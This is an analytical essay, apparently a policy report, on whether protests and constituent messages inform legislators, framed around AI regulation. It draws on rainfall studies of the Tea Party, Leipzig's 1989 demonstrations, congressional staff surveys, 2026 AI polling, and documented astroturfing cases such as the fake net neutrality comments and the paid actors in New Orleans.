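Rain on April 15 doesn't change how many people worry about taxes. A representative who knew that rain halves attendance would double the count at a wet rally before drawing conclusions from it. If she corrected perfectly and protest worked only by revealing what people already thought, we might expect rain not to affect her vote. Madestam and colleagues conclude that Lohmann's theory can't fully explain their results.

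Their argument needs a qualification, because rain can also make a crowd less informative. In the earlier example of a city of 100,000, a legislator expected 12,000 marchers if concern about AI was broad and 8,000 if it was narrow. If rain halves attendance, she should expect 6,000 or 4,000. The gap shrinks from 4,000 to 2,000, so if random variation in turnout is still 1,000, she will find it harder to tell broad concern from narrow.

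This can change her decision even though she has allowed for the rain. She started at odds of four to one against broad concern and will support a bill only if the odds reach nine to one in favor. If concern is broad, a dry march will convince her about 87 percent of the time and a wet one about 21 percent. If concern is narrow, neither is likely to convince her. So on average she is more likely to support the bill after a dry march.

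A less careful representative might forget about the weather and conclude from a small crowd that few people cared. In either case, the effect of the rain should fade. Representatives of wet districts would gradually learn what they had missed from polls, letters and later rallies, and their votes should become more like those of representatives of dry districts.

Madestam and colleagues found no sign that the effect faded. The difference in conservative ratings was, if anything, larger in 2010 than in 2009. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some fading, but the effect had clearly not disappeared.

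One possible reason, suggested by surveys, is that the larger rallies changed people's views or led to later events that did. In October 2010, eighteen months after the rallies, people in dry districts were about 6 percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly, compared with an average of 12 percent. They were also more likely to oppose higher taxes on large incomes and to say that Americans had less freedom than in 2008. This evidence is not very robust, because the effect on political beliefs was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured rain only within ten miles of each district's center.

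The growth of the movement could explain how views changed. Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson, who interviewed Tea Party activists, found that people who started local groups had often first met at a rally or another protest. A larger rally gave more of them the chance to meet. The groups then held regular meetings and recruited others. Habit alone can't explain the election results, because each extra protester could cast only one vote.

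Movement building is therefore the best explanation of the lasting effects. Representatives' failure to fully account for the rain may have contributed to the difference in 2009, when they had less other information. Signaling may also have played a part later. Voters in dry districts really had become more conservative, and larger rallies in 2010 were one way for their representatives to find that out. The study can't show whether representatives learned it from rallies, polls or their own party.

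Lohmann's theory suggests that legislators should learn little about strong concern from people who would have stayed home in the rain. But in the rainfall results, these people's attendance seems to have helped the movement a great deal. Organizers who charter buses for mildly interested people may have a similar effect, even if legislators correctly discount the larger crowd.

National organizations supported the Tea Party, but their support is unlikely to explain the difference between wet and dry counties, because they could not control where it rained.

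### Surprise and moderates in Leipzig

The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig are a better setting for testing Lohmann's claim about surprise, because people had little reason to expect them. In June 1953, half a million East Germans took part in a revolt that the regime put down by force. According to Lohmann, mass demonstrations were then unheard of until 1989. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* recounts that around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church on September 4 of that year. Nine weeks later, more than 300,000 demonstrated.

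Leipzig had roughly half a million inhabitants, so committed dissidents could have made up only a small part of a crowd that size. In Lohmann's theory, participation by moderates carries the most weight. When neighbors and colleagues who had never protested joined in, East Germans could infer that discontent reached far beyond the opposition groups.

East Germans could not have learned from published polls what the Leipzig crowds revealed. A youth research institute had been surveying them anonymously, but Lohmann believes most of the public never knew the results. In a country with free polling, people already know much of what such crowds would reveal, so an equally large protest should change fewer minds.

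The decline of the demonstrations also fits the signaling theory, but a simpler explanation is that the marchers got much of what they wanted. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989 and East Germany ceased to exist the following October, so even protesters with no interest in signaling would have stopped marching.

While the crowds were growing, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union made protest in East Germany less dangerous, and many East Germans were leaving for the West, which put separate pressure on the regime. There is also no record of how many people East Germans expected to see each Monday. Lohmann's account makes sense of the events, but the turnout figures alone can't separate the effect of surprising turnout from these other causes.

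Leipzig also provides some evidence about organizers. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995) reports that no group organized the gathering of thousands of people there on October 9, 1989. Lohmann connects organization with weaker protest, and points out that in Italy and West Germany, too, the total number of protests peaked when the number of unorganized ones did. But organizers may become more important because spontaneous enthusiasm is fading, and may keep a movement going that would otherwise have ended sooner, so this pattern doesn't show that they weaken protests.

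Lohmann also studied demonstrations for and against the 1991 Gulf War in San Francisco and Kansas City, Missouri, and concluded that they supported the signaling hypothesis. San Francisco has a long history of antiwar protest, so people expect large antiwar crowds there. In theory, politicians should therefore learn less from a large antiwar march in San Francisco than from one in Kansas City, and more from a large march in favor of the war.

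This comparison is a better test of who demonstrates than of whether demonstrators influence policy. It covers two cities over a few weeks, during a war the government had little intention of abandoning.

### Rival explanations

Legislators might do what protesters want for at least four reasons other than signaling. They may fear losing their seats, respond to news coverage, want the disruption to stop, or have been about to act anyway.

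Fear of losing an election is the hardest explanation to separate from signaling, because signaling theory also assumes that legislators learn from protest partly to protect their seats. But a representative might already know how angry a group is and ignore it until it has enough volunteers and money to defeat her. Protest would then matter because it built the group's organization, even if it changed nobody's estimate of public concern. The Tea Party results fit this explanation well, since larger rallies were followed by more organizers, donations and Republican votes.

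Gause found that legislators in both safer and more vulnerable seats generally favored low-resource protesters, though electoral vulnerability changed how much they did. This is some evidence that fear of losing elections doesn't fully explain why legislators respond to protest, although even a legislator in a safe seat may worry about a challenger from her own party.

News coverage is a separate problem for any study that takes its list of protests from a newspaper. Gause's data include only protests that the *New York Times* reported, so they can't show whether legislators would have responded to the same protests without the coverage. Madestam and colleagues measured coverage directly and found that local newspapers in dry areas each published about one more article on the Tea Party in the week of the rallies, an increase of 20 to 25 percent. After that, the difference was usually close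 to zero, though it returned around a few important dates, such as the 2010 rallies. A steady difference in coverage therefore can't explain the lasting change in votes, though coverage may have strengthened the effect of the rallies.

Disruption can influence legislators even if they learn nothing about public opinion. A government may settle with striking truck drivers to reopen the roads, without believing that the public supports them. Bernardi and colleagues similarly suggest that legislators may pass laws on housing or unemployment to get noisy protesters out of the public eye. The Tea Party rallies caused little disruption, so disruption can't explain why representatives voted more conservatively after them.

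The last explanation is that groups protest when they expect to win. If organizers can tell that a bill is about to pass, they may hold a march the week before and claim credit. This would make protest look more effective than it is. People also protest when a government is about to do something they hate, which would make protest look less effective than it is. Bernardi and colleagues mention this as a possible reason their estimate for protest was slightly negative. Of the studies here, only the rainfall study largely removes both problems, because organizers had set the date before they knew the weather.

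None of these studies separates signaling from all the rival explanations. A better test would combine random changes in turnout with a record of what legislators knew. For example, researchers could ask representatives before a series of marches how many people they expected, and afterwards tell a random half of them how many people the weather or a canceled train had kept away. If this information led representatives to take small crowds in bad weather more seriously, they would be using turnout to judge public concern. Otherwise, they would probably be responding to something else.

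The existing evidence is also old. The votes Gause studied and the American part of Bernardi and colleagues' data are from before 1998, and the Tea Party rallies took place in 2009. Gause told Schmidt that the internet may have made the large turnout at abortion-rights protests in 2022 possible, because people could learn online where to go and why the issue mattered. If organizing online makes it easier to draw a crowd, legislators should expect larger crowds than they did in the 1990s and be less impressed by the same turnout.

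## Surveys of legislative staff and polls on AI

Because voting records after a protest don't show what legislators thought the public wanted beforehand, researchers have tried to find out by asking legislators and their aides. Aides in the US Congress sort the mail, log phone calls and recommend how to vote, so letters often reach the member as a tally in a briefing.

### Which messages staff say they take seriously

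The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices on management, has repeatedly asked staff what would influence an undecided lawmaker. According to its *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 99 percent of staff surveyed in 2004, 97 percent in 2010 and 94 percent in 2015 thought in-person visits from constituents would have "some" or "a lot" of influence.

The answer "a lot" distinguishes better between kinds of contact. Training slides by the Congressional Management Foundation give figures for visits. ClickZ's *Traditional Tops Social for Congressional Advocacy* reports the figure for individualized emails, which comes from a survey of more than 250 staff. RESULTS, an advocacy group that trains volunteers to lobby, reports the figure for form messages.

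| Contact | Staff who said it has "a lot" of influence |
|---|---|
| Visit from constituents | 54% |
| Individualized email | 19% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 7% |
| Form email or letter | 1% |

These numbers come from more than one survey, so a gap of a few points would mean little, but most of the gaps are large. The pattern is roughly what signaling theory predicts. A constituent who visits gives up more than a lobbyist who is paid to visit or a constituent who writes an email, and writing an original email takes more effort than sending a prepared one.

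Staff may also prefer visits because they learn more from them. A House deputy chief of staff quoted in the slides valued meetings for the chance to ask questions, and 91 percent of staff said information about a bill's local impact would help. A form email offers neither, however much its sender cares. Marches could help separate the two explanations, because marchers give up a lot of time but convey little more than a slogan. However, the figures in the table cover only visits and mail.

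Staff also doubt that the people named on form messages sent them. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*, half of staff believed that identical messages were sent in constituents' names without their knowledge or consent, and another 25 percent were unsure. Offices therefore give much less weight to form campaigns, even honest ones, and 89 percent of staff wanted a way to tell honest campaigns from the rest.

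Staff can recognize a form letter because it matches the others, but a language model can word each letter differently and mention the constituent's town. Such a letter would look like an individualized email, which 92 percent of staff said would have some or a lot of influence, according to a 2017 announcement by the Congressional Management Foundation. In Kreps and Kriner's experiment, legislators' offices seemed unable to recognize emails written by GPT-3. The staff surveys predate models that can write such letters, so they can't show whether staff have since become suspicious of personal mail too. If offices come to distrust all written mail, constituents who turn up in person should gain influence by comparison.

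### What staff may not admit

Staff have reasons to say they listen to constituents, whether or not they do. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016. More than 80 percent said constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to the advice they gave. Respondents rated worry about primary opponents least important, but one would expect aides to say this even in an office where that was the main worry.

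As a check, the researchers asked staff which arguments other offices had used to persuade them, assuming that colleagues would know what worked. The answers largely matched what staff said about themselves.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used a list experiment for a more embarrassing question, whether campaign contributors had changed how staff thought about a policy. They showed half the staff a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative, and asked how many, but not which, had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to the member's campaign. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which implies that about 45 percent of staff had gained a new perspective from a contributor. With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

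Low response rates are a further problem. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues heard from 101 people in 91 offices, 9.6 percent of those they contacted, and put the rate for the foundation's surveys at about 15 percent. LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) describes a survey that went to more than 12,000 staff and received 525 replies. Many offices forbid staff to answer surveys. The 101 respondents resembled senior staff in general, except that 54 percent worked for Democrats, compared with 43 percent of all senior staff.

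Staff who answer surveys truthfully can still be wrong about what influences a lawmaker. The field experiments that measured votes after phone calls and emails are therefore better evidence of influence.

### How well politicians know what constituents want

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also asked staff to estimate what percentage of their constituents supported each of five policies, then compared the guesses with estimates from large opinion surveys. Background checks for gun buyers had between 73 and 95 percent support in every constituency, and 91 percent of staff underestimated that support. For limits on carbon dioxide emissions, 78 percent underestimated it.

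Staff were no more accurate when they expected a close race. Republican aides who expected their boss to win by only two points still misjudged voters' views on background checks by an estimated 43 points. This casts doubt on the assumption in signaling models that politicians who want to keep their seats draw sensible conclusions about voters.

Politicians make similar mistakes. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) surveyed about 1,800 candidates for state legislatures in October 2014, with a response rate of 20.8 percent. The table compares their average guesses with actual support in the average district.

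| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Police may question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

Politicians from districts with more support for a policy generally gave higher estimates of that support, but the estimates were too conservative almost everywhere.

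Broockman and Skovron suspect that the politicians were misled by who contacts them. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact Republican members. The rational policymaker in Lohmann's model would allow for this difference in how often each side makes contact. If Broockman and Skovron are right, real politicians allow for it too little, so the more active side gains from being active.

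The evidence for this is a correlation, and staff may instead be projecting their own views onto the public. Estimates of a policy's support differed by 17 to 36 points between staff who personally supported it and staff who opposed it. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, a researcher described a later study that also found that elites believe the public shares their views, but found less support for a general conservative bias. Projection can't fully explain the 2014 results, though, because Democratic politicians also overestimated how conservative their constituents were.

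Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 of the staff in 2017 and learned that offices generally log every call, email and letter by issue and position, and often use the tallies in deciding how to vote and what to work on. But the tallies cover only people who made contact, some of them at the office's request. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, found that congressional offices also ask people with a stake in an issue for their opinions.

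Who sends the letters also seems to matter. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked staff to imagine receiving 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill, and varied who had sent them. Of those told that the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 percent thought the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34 percent when the writers were described only as constituents and 29 percent when they were described as members of a nonprofit citizens' group.

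Signaling theory recommends nearly the opposite, because an employer can press its staff to write. Aides may assume that employees know more about a bill that affects their firm, or they may be thinking of local jobs. Only 17 to 36 people read each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. If the pattern holds for AI, a letter from an AI company's employee would change an aide's view of the district more than one from a member of an AI safety group. The experiment focused on who the writers were, so it doesn't show whether 200 letters impressed staff more than two.

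### What Americans told pollsters about AI in 2026

Polls now clearly show legislators how many people share a general unease about AI. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Those who said "too fast" included 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

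Support for regulation was even wider in a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults taken the same week. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 91 percent considered guardrails on AI important, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The second question is more useful because it mentions a drawback, but the answers are still cheap talk, since most respondents would not notice what they had given up if AI development slowed.

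Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. But a respondent could agree because she fears that an advanced system will escape its developers, or because she wants a doctor to check a computer's diagnosis. The share who worry about catastrophe is therefore at most about 8 in 10, and may be much lower.

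About as many people wanted the government to protect workers, but fewer fear for their own jobs. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of workers in a Gallup poll worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in rural Minnesota who imagined driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. His worry gives him a personal reason to act that someone who favors protecting workers in general doesn't have.

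Data centers house the computers that run AI systems. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent opposed building one in their community and 21 percent supported it. Opponents may dislike the noise, the electricity use or AI itself, and some might accept a data center built in another county.

Labow's summary of what people want the government to prioritize doesn't mention children. A parent worried mainly about chatbots would probably say that AI is developing too fast, but that answer wouldn't distinguish her from someone who fears human extinction.

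### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

People give AI less priority when they compare it with other issues. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults from October 8 to 12 which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections, and EconoTimes reported the results.

| Issue | Among the most important |
|---|---|
| Economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| War with Iran | 64% |
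| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

Thirty-five percent is a large minority for a new issue, but respondents could pick as many issues as they liked. On average, they picked more than three of these five alone, so many who picked AI may have cared more about several other issues.

In October, Gallup asked registered voters how important various issues were to their vote for Congress. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war ranked highest. According to *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026), 50 percent called the economy "extremely important," and the same share said this of health care. EconoTimes reports that 30 percent said it of the construction of data centers. The Pew Research Center used a looser standard than Gallup, and 84 percent of registered voters said the economy was "very important"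 to their vote, according to *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026).

In Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would be most important to voters in November. Ninety-three percent chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent chose AI or data centers.

The 6 percent is the share of staff who included AI among their three choices, so comparing it with the public's 35 percent does not show that staff misjudged voters again. Staff were roughly right about how AI ranked among voters' concerns. An aide who correctly believed that a third of voters cared about AI would still have left it off her list, because more voters cared about the economy, health care and the cost of living.

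A voter can also call AI important, or be very worried about it, without changing her vote over it, and none of these questions measured whether respondents would. She may also see no way to vote on the issue. In the September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. If two candidates take similar positions on AI, even a voter who cares only about AI can't reward or punish either of them for it.

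### What a crowd could add to the polls

A legislator who has read these polls already knows that most Americans are uneasy about AI, so a march that shows only this should not change her mind. But she may not have absorbed them. Other surveys from 2014 also showed very high support for background checks, and politicians still guessed that support was 48 percent. A popular policy can look unpopular to legislators when its supporters are quiet, and this could easily happen with AI safety standards. If it does, even a crowd could correct her estimate of how widespread support is.

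National polls also contain little information about any one district. A sample of 2,140 adults includes about five people for each of the 435 House districts, and representatives can't afford to run good polls of their own on every bill. Marchers who can show that they live in the district therefore give its representative information that a national poll doesn't, although turnout also depends on organizers' skill, which may vary between districts as much as concern does.

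Protest turnout can also show which concerns people will act on. If thousands protest against a data center and a few dozen march about loss of control, a legislator learns that more people in her district will act on the first concern, even though support for human control was slightly higher in the polls than opposition to data centers. She can learn this only if organizers keep the two subjects separate.

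Survey questions about an issue's importance give some information about intensity, as Cavaillé and colleagues found, but a march also tests what people will give up. A poll can supply the breadth in the earlier formula relating turnout to breadth and intensity, so the turnout at one march is enough to estimate the intensity.

Suppose that 64 percent of a city's 100,000 adults are concerned and that marching takes six hours. If concerned people are willing to give up an average of one hour, about 160 of them will march. If they are willing to give up an average of an hour and a half, about 1,170 will. The second crowd is about seven times as large, but no ordinary poll question could detect that half-hour difference.

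The 64 percent who say AI is moving too fast may not be the right group, though. Turnout would also be 1,170 if only 2 percent of adults were willing to give up any time, but those 2,000 people would be willing to give up about eleven hours on average. A legislator counting votes has more reason to worry about this second city, because people willing to sacrifice that much are more likely to base their vote on the issue.

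She could tell the cities apart by the turnout at a more demanding protest. If organizers asked people to spend 24 hours at the state capitol over several days, the formula predicts that nobody would come from the first city and about 235 people from the second. The formula is only a rough guide, but when a poll has already shown that mild concern is common, a few hundred people at a demanding protest can be better evidence of strong concern than a larger crowd at an easy one.

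## Case reports of manufactured support in other issue campaigns

Legislators seldom learn who paid for a protest or a letter campaign. In a few American disputes, prosecutors, journalists or a congressional committee identified the sponsors from contracts, emails and confessions. These cases show what sponsors buy and, less clearly, whether officials are deceived.

### Net neutrality: millions of borrowed names

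In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC invited public comments and received more than 22 million, a record. After an investigation, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

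The broadband industry paid for the campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. Common Dreams (2021), quoting the attorney general's report, reports that it cost $4.2 million. The money went through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T and Comcast. The campaign's organizers hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. The lead generators were supposed to attract people with gift cards and sweepstakes entries and then ask them to join the campaign, but nearly all of these companies made up the responses instead. They used real people's names and personal information without permission, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

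Each fake comment cost about 50 cents. The FCC would not have learned much more from an honest version of the campaign, because someone who signs a comment to enter a sweepstakes may have no opinion about internet regulation.

Roughly 9.3 million fake comments also supported net neutrality, and a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. No company had to pay for the student's comments. An official who counted only the fakes would have thought the public favored net neutrality by 52 to 48. The fakes on both sides outnumbered the remaining four million or so comments, which may have been honest, by more than four to one.

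The attorney general's report concluded that many of the industry's comments gave the FCC "cover" for the repeal, but there is no good evidence that they changed the decision. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, had voted against the rules when the agency adopted them in 2015. People had begun finding their own names on comments they never wrote before the FCC voted in December 2017, and the commissioners still repealed the rules on a party-line vote.

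The campaign also sent Congress about 500,000 fabricated letters, according to Free Press' *New York Attorney General Finds the Broadband Industry Funded Illegal Scheme* (2021), a statement by a group that supports net neutrality. Members of Congress had more reason than the FCC to care about the number of letters, since the supposed writers could vote against them.

The contractors paid the penalties. Three lead generators responsible for more than 5.3 million of the fake comments agreed to pay over $4.4 million, and two of them had used the same methods to influence other agencies and lawmakers (Route Fifty, *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments*, 2021). Two years later, three more companies agreed to pay a total of about $615,000 (Insurance Journal, *3 Companies Fined for Millions of Fake Comments to FCC*, 2023). The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies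 had directly known about the fraud (Next TV, *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*). A company can therefore benefit from fraud it didn't commit if it hires a contractor to deliver millions of comments and doesn't ask how the contractor gets them.

### Forged letters about the 2009 climate bill

Adding a few fake form letters to a congressional office's mail would achieve very little. One Michigan Republican said her office received about 10,000 messages about the 2009 Waxman-Markey climate bill, roughly 70 percent of them against it. But a letter from a respected local organization may have more influence than a form letter, because the organization has members and a reputation in the district.

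The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, a trade association, wanted such letters. It said it wanted to change the bill to hold down electricity prices, not defeat it. The coalition's president, Miller (2009), told Congress in *Testimony of Steve Miller* that the Hawthorn Group was the coalition's main consultant for public campaigns. In June 2009, about two weeks before the House voted, Hawthorn hired Bonner & Associates for $43,500 to seek support from veterans', minority and senior organizations.

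*Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010), the transcript of a hearing by the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, describes how Bonner hired a temporary employee to work on the campaign. On his first day, he produced five forged letters in the name of the Charlottesville branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. Another letter bore the name of a dead member of a defunct branch of the American Association of University Women. Bonner submitted 58 letters altogether, and the coalition's lawyers judged 14 of them false or doubtful.

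The contract works out to $750 a letter, about 1,500 times the price of a fake net neutrality comment. Sponsors will evidently pay far more for a letter from an organization than for a comment in a stranger's name.

Bonner's managers discovered the forgeries on June 22 or 23. They fired the employee and told their client, but nobody told the members of Congress before the vote on June 26. Bonner's staff called two of the three affected offices on July 1 but didn't get through until July 13. Apparently they never contacted the third. Representative Tom Perriello of Virginia learned of the fraud from Creciendo Juntos, a Hispanic community network in his district whose name was on one of the letters. His staff then searched its mail for similar wording and found the five NAACP forgeries.

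Perriello had voted for the bill anyway. He told the committee that he regularly spoke with many of these groups, so it was "a little naive" to think he would never learn their real views. The other two recipients, Kathleen Dahlkemper and Christopher Carney, were also Democrats from what Roll Call (2009) called swing districts. Both voted against the bill, but so did 42 other Democrats, and no evidence connects their votes to the letters. The bill passed 219 to 212, so four switched votes would have defeated it.

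The forgeries drew attention away from the other 44 letters, which came from organizations the lawyers had no reason to doubt. Bonner trained its callers with talking points that included asking people what would happen if their utility bill doubled. Bonner said Hawthorn had supplied the talking points, while the coalition's president said the coalition had never suggested that the legislation would double anyone's rates. An organization that signed a letter after such a call may have sincerely agreed with it, but a legislator reading the letter would have learned as much about the caller's script as about local opinion.

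After the hearing was announced, the coalition said it had reprimanded three executives and imposed financial penalties on them, and would not pay Bonner. Bonner promised to call back every group that signed a letter before delivering it. Congress did not change the disclosure rules. The Electricity Forum's *Forged letters went unreported* points out that federal lobbying law did not require sponsors to report what they spent on stirring up constituents. A requirement to do so had been dropped from an ethics bill in 2007.

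### Paid actors in New Orleans

Hawthorn was involved in another case eight years later. Entergy New Orleans, the city's electric utility, needed the city council's approval for a $210 million gas-fired power plant. In October 2017, a reporter for the local news site The Lens saw about fifty people in matching orange shirts walk into a public hearing to support the plant, according to the site's article *Entergy acknowledges astroturfing campaign for power plant*.

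Entergy hired Hawthorn, which hired Crowds on Demand, a company that supplies people for events. The Lens' *Documents show Entergy, PR firm knew more about astroturfing campaign* (2018) reports that dozens of people in orange shirts were paid $60 to attend a city council meeting or $200 to deliver a prewritten speech. Some were professional actors. One said his job was to sit through the meeting and clap whenever a speaker criticized wind and solar power, according to Common Dreams' *'Mind-Boggling': Paid Actors Flooded City Council Meetings* (2018). Raw Story's *Energy company busted for hiring actors to pose as activists* (2018) quotes what appears to be the actors' nondisclosure agreement, which included the instruction to "tell nobody you're being paid."

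Fifty people at $60 each would cost $3,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of the plant. People in orange also took enough of the hearing room's limited seats to keep others out, an effect that the usual models of protest omit. In *At Power Plant Approval Meeting, Paid Actors Spoke*, Earthjustice complains that residents were locked out while the actors were inside.

Suppose a room holds 200 people, and 120 opponents and 80 supporters would fill it if nobody were paid to attend. If 50 hired supporters arrive early and take seats that opponents would have used, the council sees 130 supporters and 70 opponents. A councillor who finds out about all 50 and subtracts them counts 80 supporters and 70 opponents. She still undercounts the opponents by 50, because she can't see the ones left in the corridor.

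The council approved the plant by six votes to one in March 2018. The Lens exposed the payments in May. The council, which by then had several new members, voted unanimously to hire an independent investigator, and its president called the practice "repulsive," according to the New Orleans City Council's *Council Utility Chair Conveys Demand for Documents*. Entergy first denied hiring actors, then said its contractors had paid them without its knowledge. The investigators concluded that Entergy knew. According to The Loyola Maroon's *Investigation sheds light on possible Entergy dishonesty*, the company disputed this and said the report had left out letters showing that Hawthorn had assured it nobody was being paid.

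The council fined Entergy $5 million but let the plant go ahead, and it opened in 2020. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group that opposed the plant, had pointed out in *Investigation into Entergy New Orleans’ Paid Actors* (2018) that Entergy would earn a profit of more than 11 percent on it. If that rate applied to the whole $210 million, one year's profit would be over four times the fine.

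There is little sign that the actors changed the result. Three of the six councillors in favor would have had to switch sides to defeat the plant. The later council also kept the plant despite knowing about the payments, but this is weaker evidence because a plant is harder to cancel once the company has started spending money on it.

### Emails against clean-air rules in California

The strongest evidence that a campaign of this kind changed a decision comes from Southern California, although it is still unclear how much of that campaign was fake. In 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, considered charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. It estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected the rules seven to five in June,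 after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had commissioned the emails from CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for contacting officials. Klink would not tell reporters who had paid, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. That connection is suggestive, but the firm has more than a hundred clients.

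The agency's staff became suspicious and wrote to 172 of the people named on the emails. Five replied. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that two had sent their emails and three knew nothing about them. If those five were typical, about 12,000 of the 20,000 emails were sent without the supposed writer's knowledge. If everyone who didn't reply had sent their email, the figure would be about 350. People surprised to learn of an email in their name may be especially likely to reply, so the true number could be well below 12,000. The agency reasonably called the check inconclusive.

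Staff found other oddities, including an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has denied using AI to write the emails. It matters more whether the people named on the emails agreed to send them than whether AI wrote them.

Klink and Clevinger describe the campaign differently in a sponsored Campaigns & Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink says he needed "real emails from real voters" and that CiviClick guaranteed results. Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people from its own database of advocates. If so, at most about 4 percent of them sent one of the 20,000 emails. An official who knew that would have been much less impressed than one who saw only the emails.

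Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The agency usually received only a handful of comments on an agenda item, so they had reason to notice the emails. Klink also credits the emails, though he was advertising his own success. Clevinger says that the campaign won by one vote, but one switched vote would only have produced a tie.

The board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if it adopted the rules, nearly forty local governments opposed them, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about the cost. Emails that swayed even one or two members could have changed the result of such a close vote, but nobody has shown that any emails did so, or that those emails were fake.

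In February 2026 environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). The air-quality agency considered a more secure way to submit comments but, when Takemura wrote, had not set a date to reconsider the rules.

A smaller campaign may have had a similar effect in the San Francisco Bay Area. Staff at the regional air district recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year after receiving dozens of emails urging more study of its costs. At least 85 of the emails came from a software company paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the campaign, though the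 council would not say what the money was for. An agency that rarely hears from the public can mistake 85 emails for widespread local opposition, though that number would have made no difference to the FCC.

Officials in New Mexico had a chance to act on suspected fraud before making a decision. In August 2026 the state's environment department changed its comment portal after reports of fraudulent submissions supporting air permits for a data center (KSFR, *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports*, 2026). The permit was still pending in October, when the attorney general warned that a "substantial share" of the comments raised concerns (Bowling, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, 2026). One Albuquerque resident said someone had submitted comments supporting the project in her name without her knowledge.

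### Real people and sponsors' money

Most corporate campaigns don't need to forge support. The consultants in Walker's *Grassroots for Hire* favor people with a record of political activity or strong partisan views, because they are more likely to agree to take part. CiviClick seems to use its database of advocates in the same way. The people recruited may be sincere, but they are not a cross-section of the district, and many would have needed little persuasion.

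Walker also concludes that deceptive campaigns are often ineffective. This gives a sponsor a practical reason to look for real supporters first and to pay for the time and skill needed to find them.

In the summer of 2009, as a climate bill moved to the Senate, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, helped organize a series of rallies under the name Energy Citizens. Greenpeace obtained and published a memo in which the institute's president asked member companies to encourage their employees to attend. The institute would pay for organizers and logistics. Many people at the first rally, in Houston, worked for oil companies and came by bus from their offices in the middle of the day.

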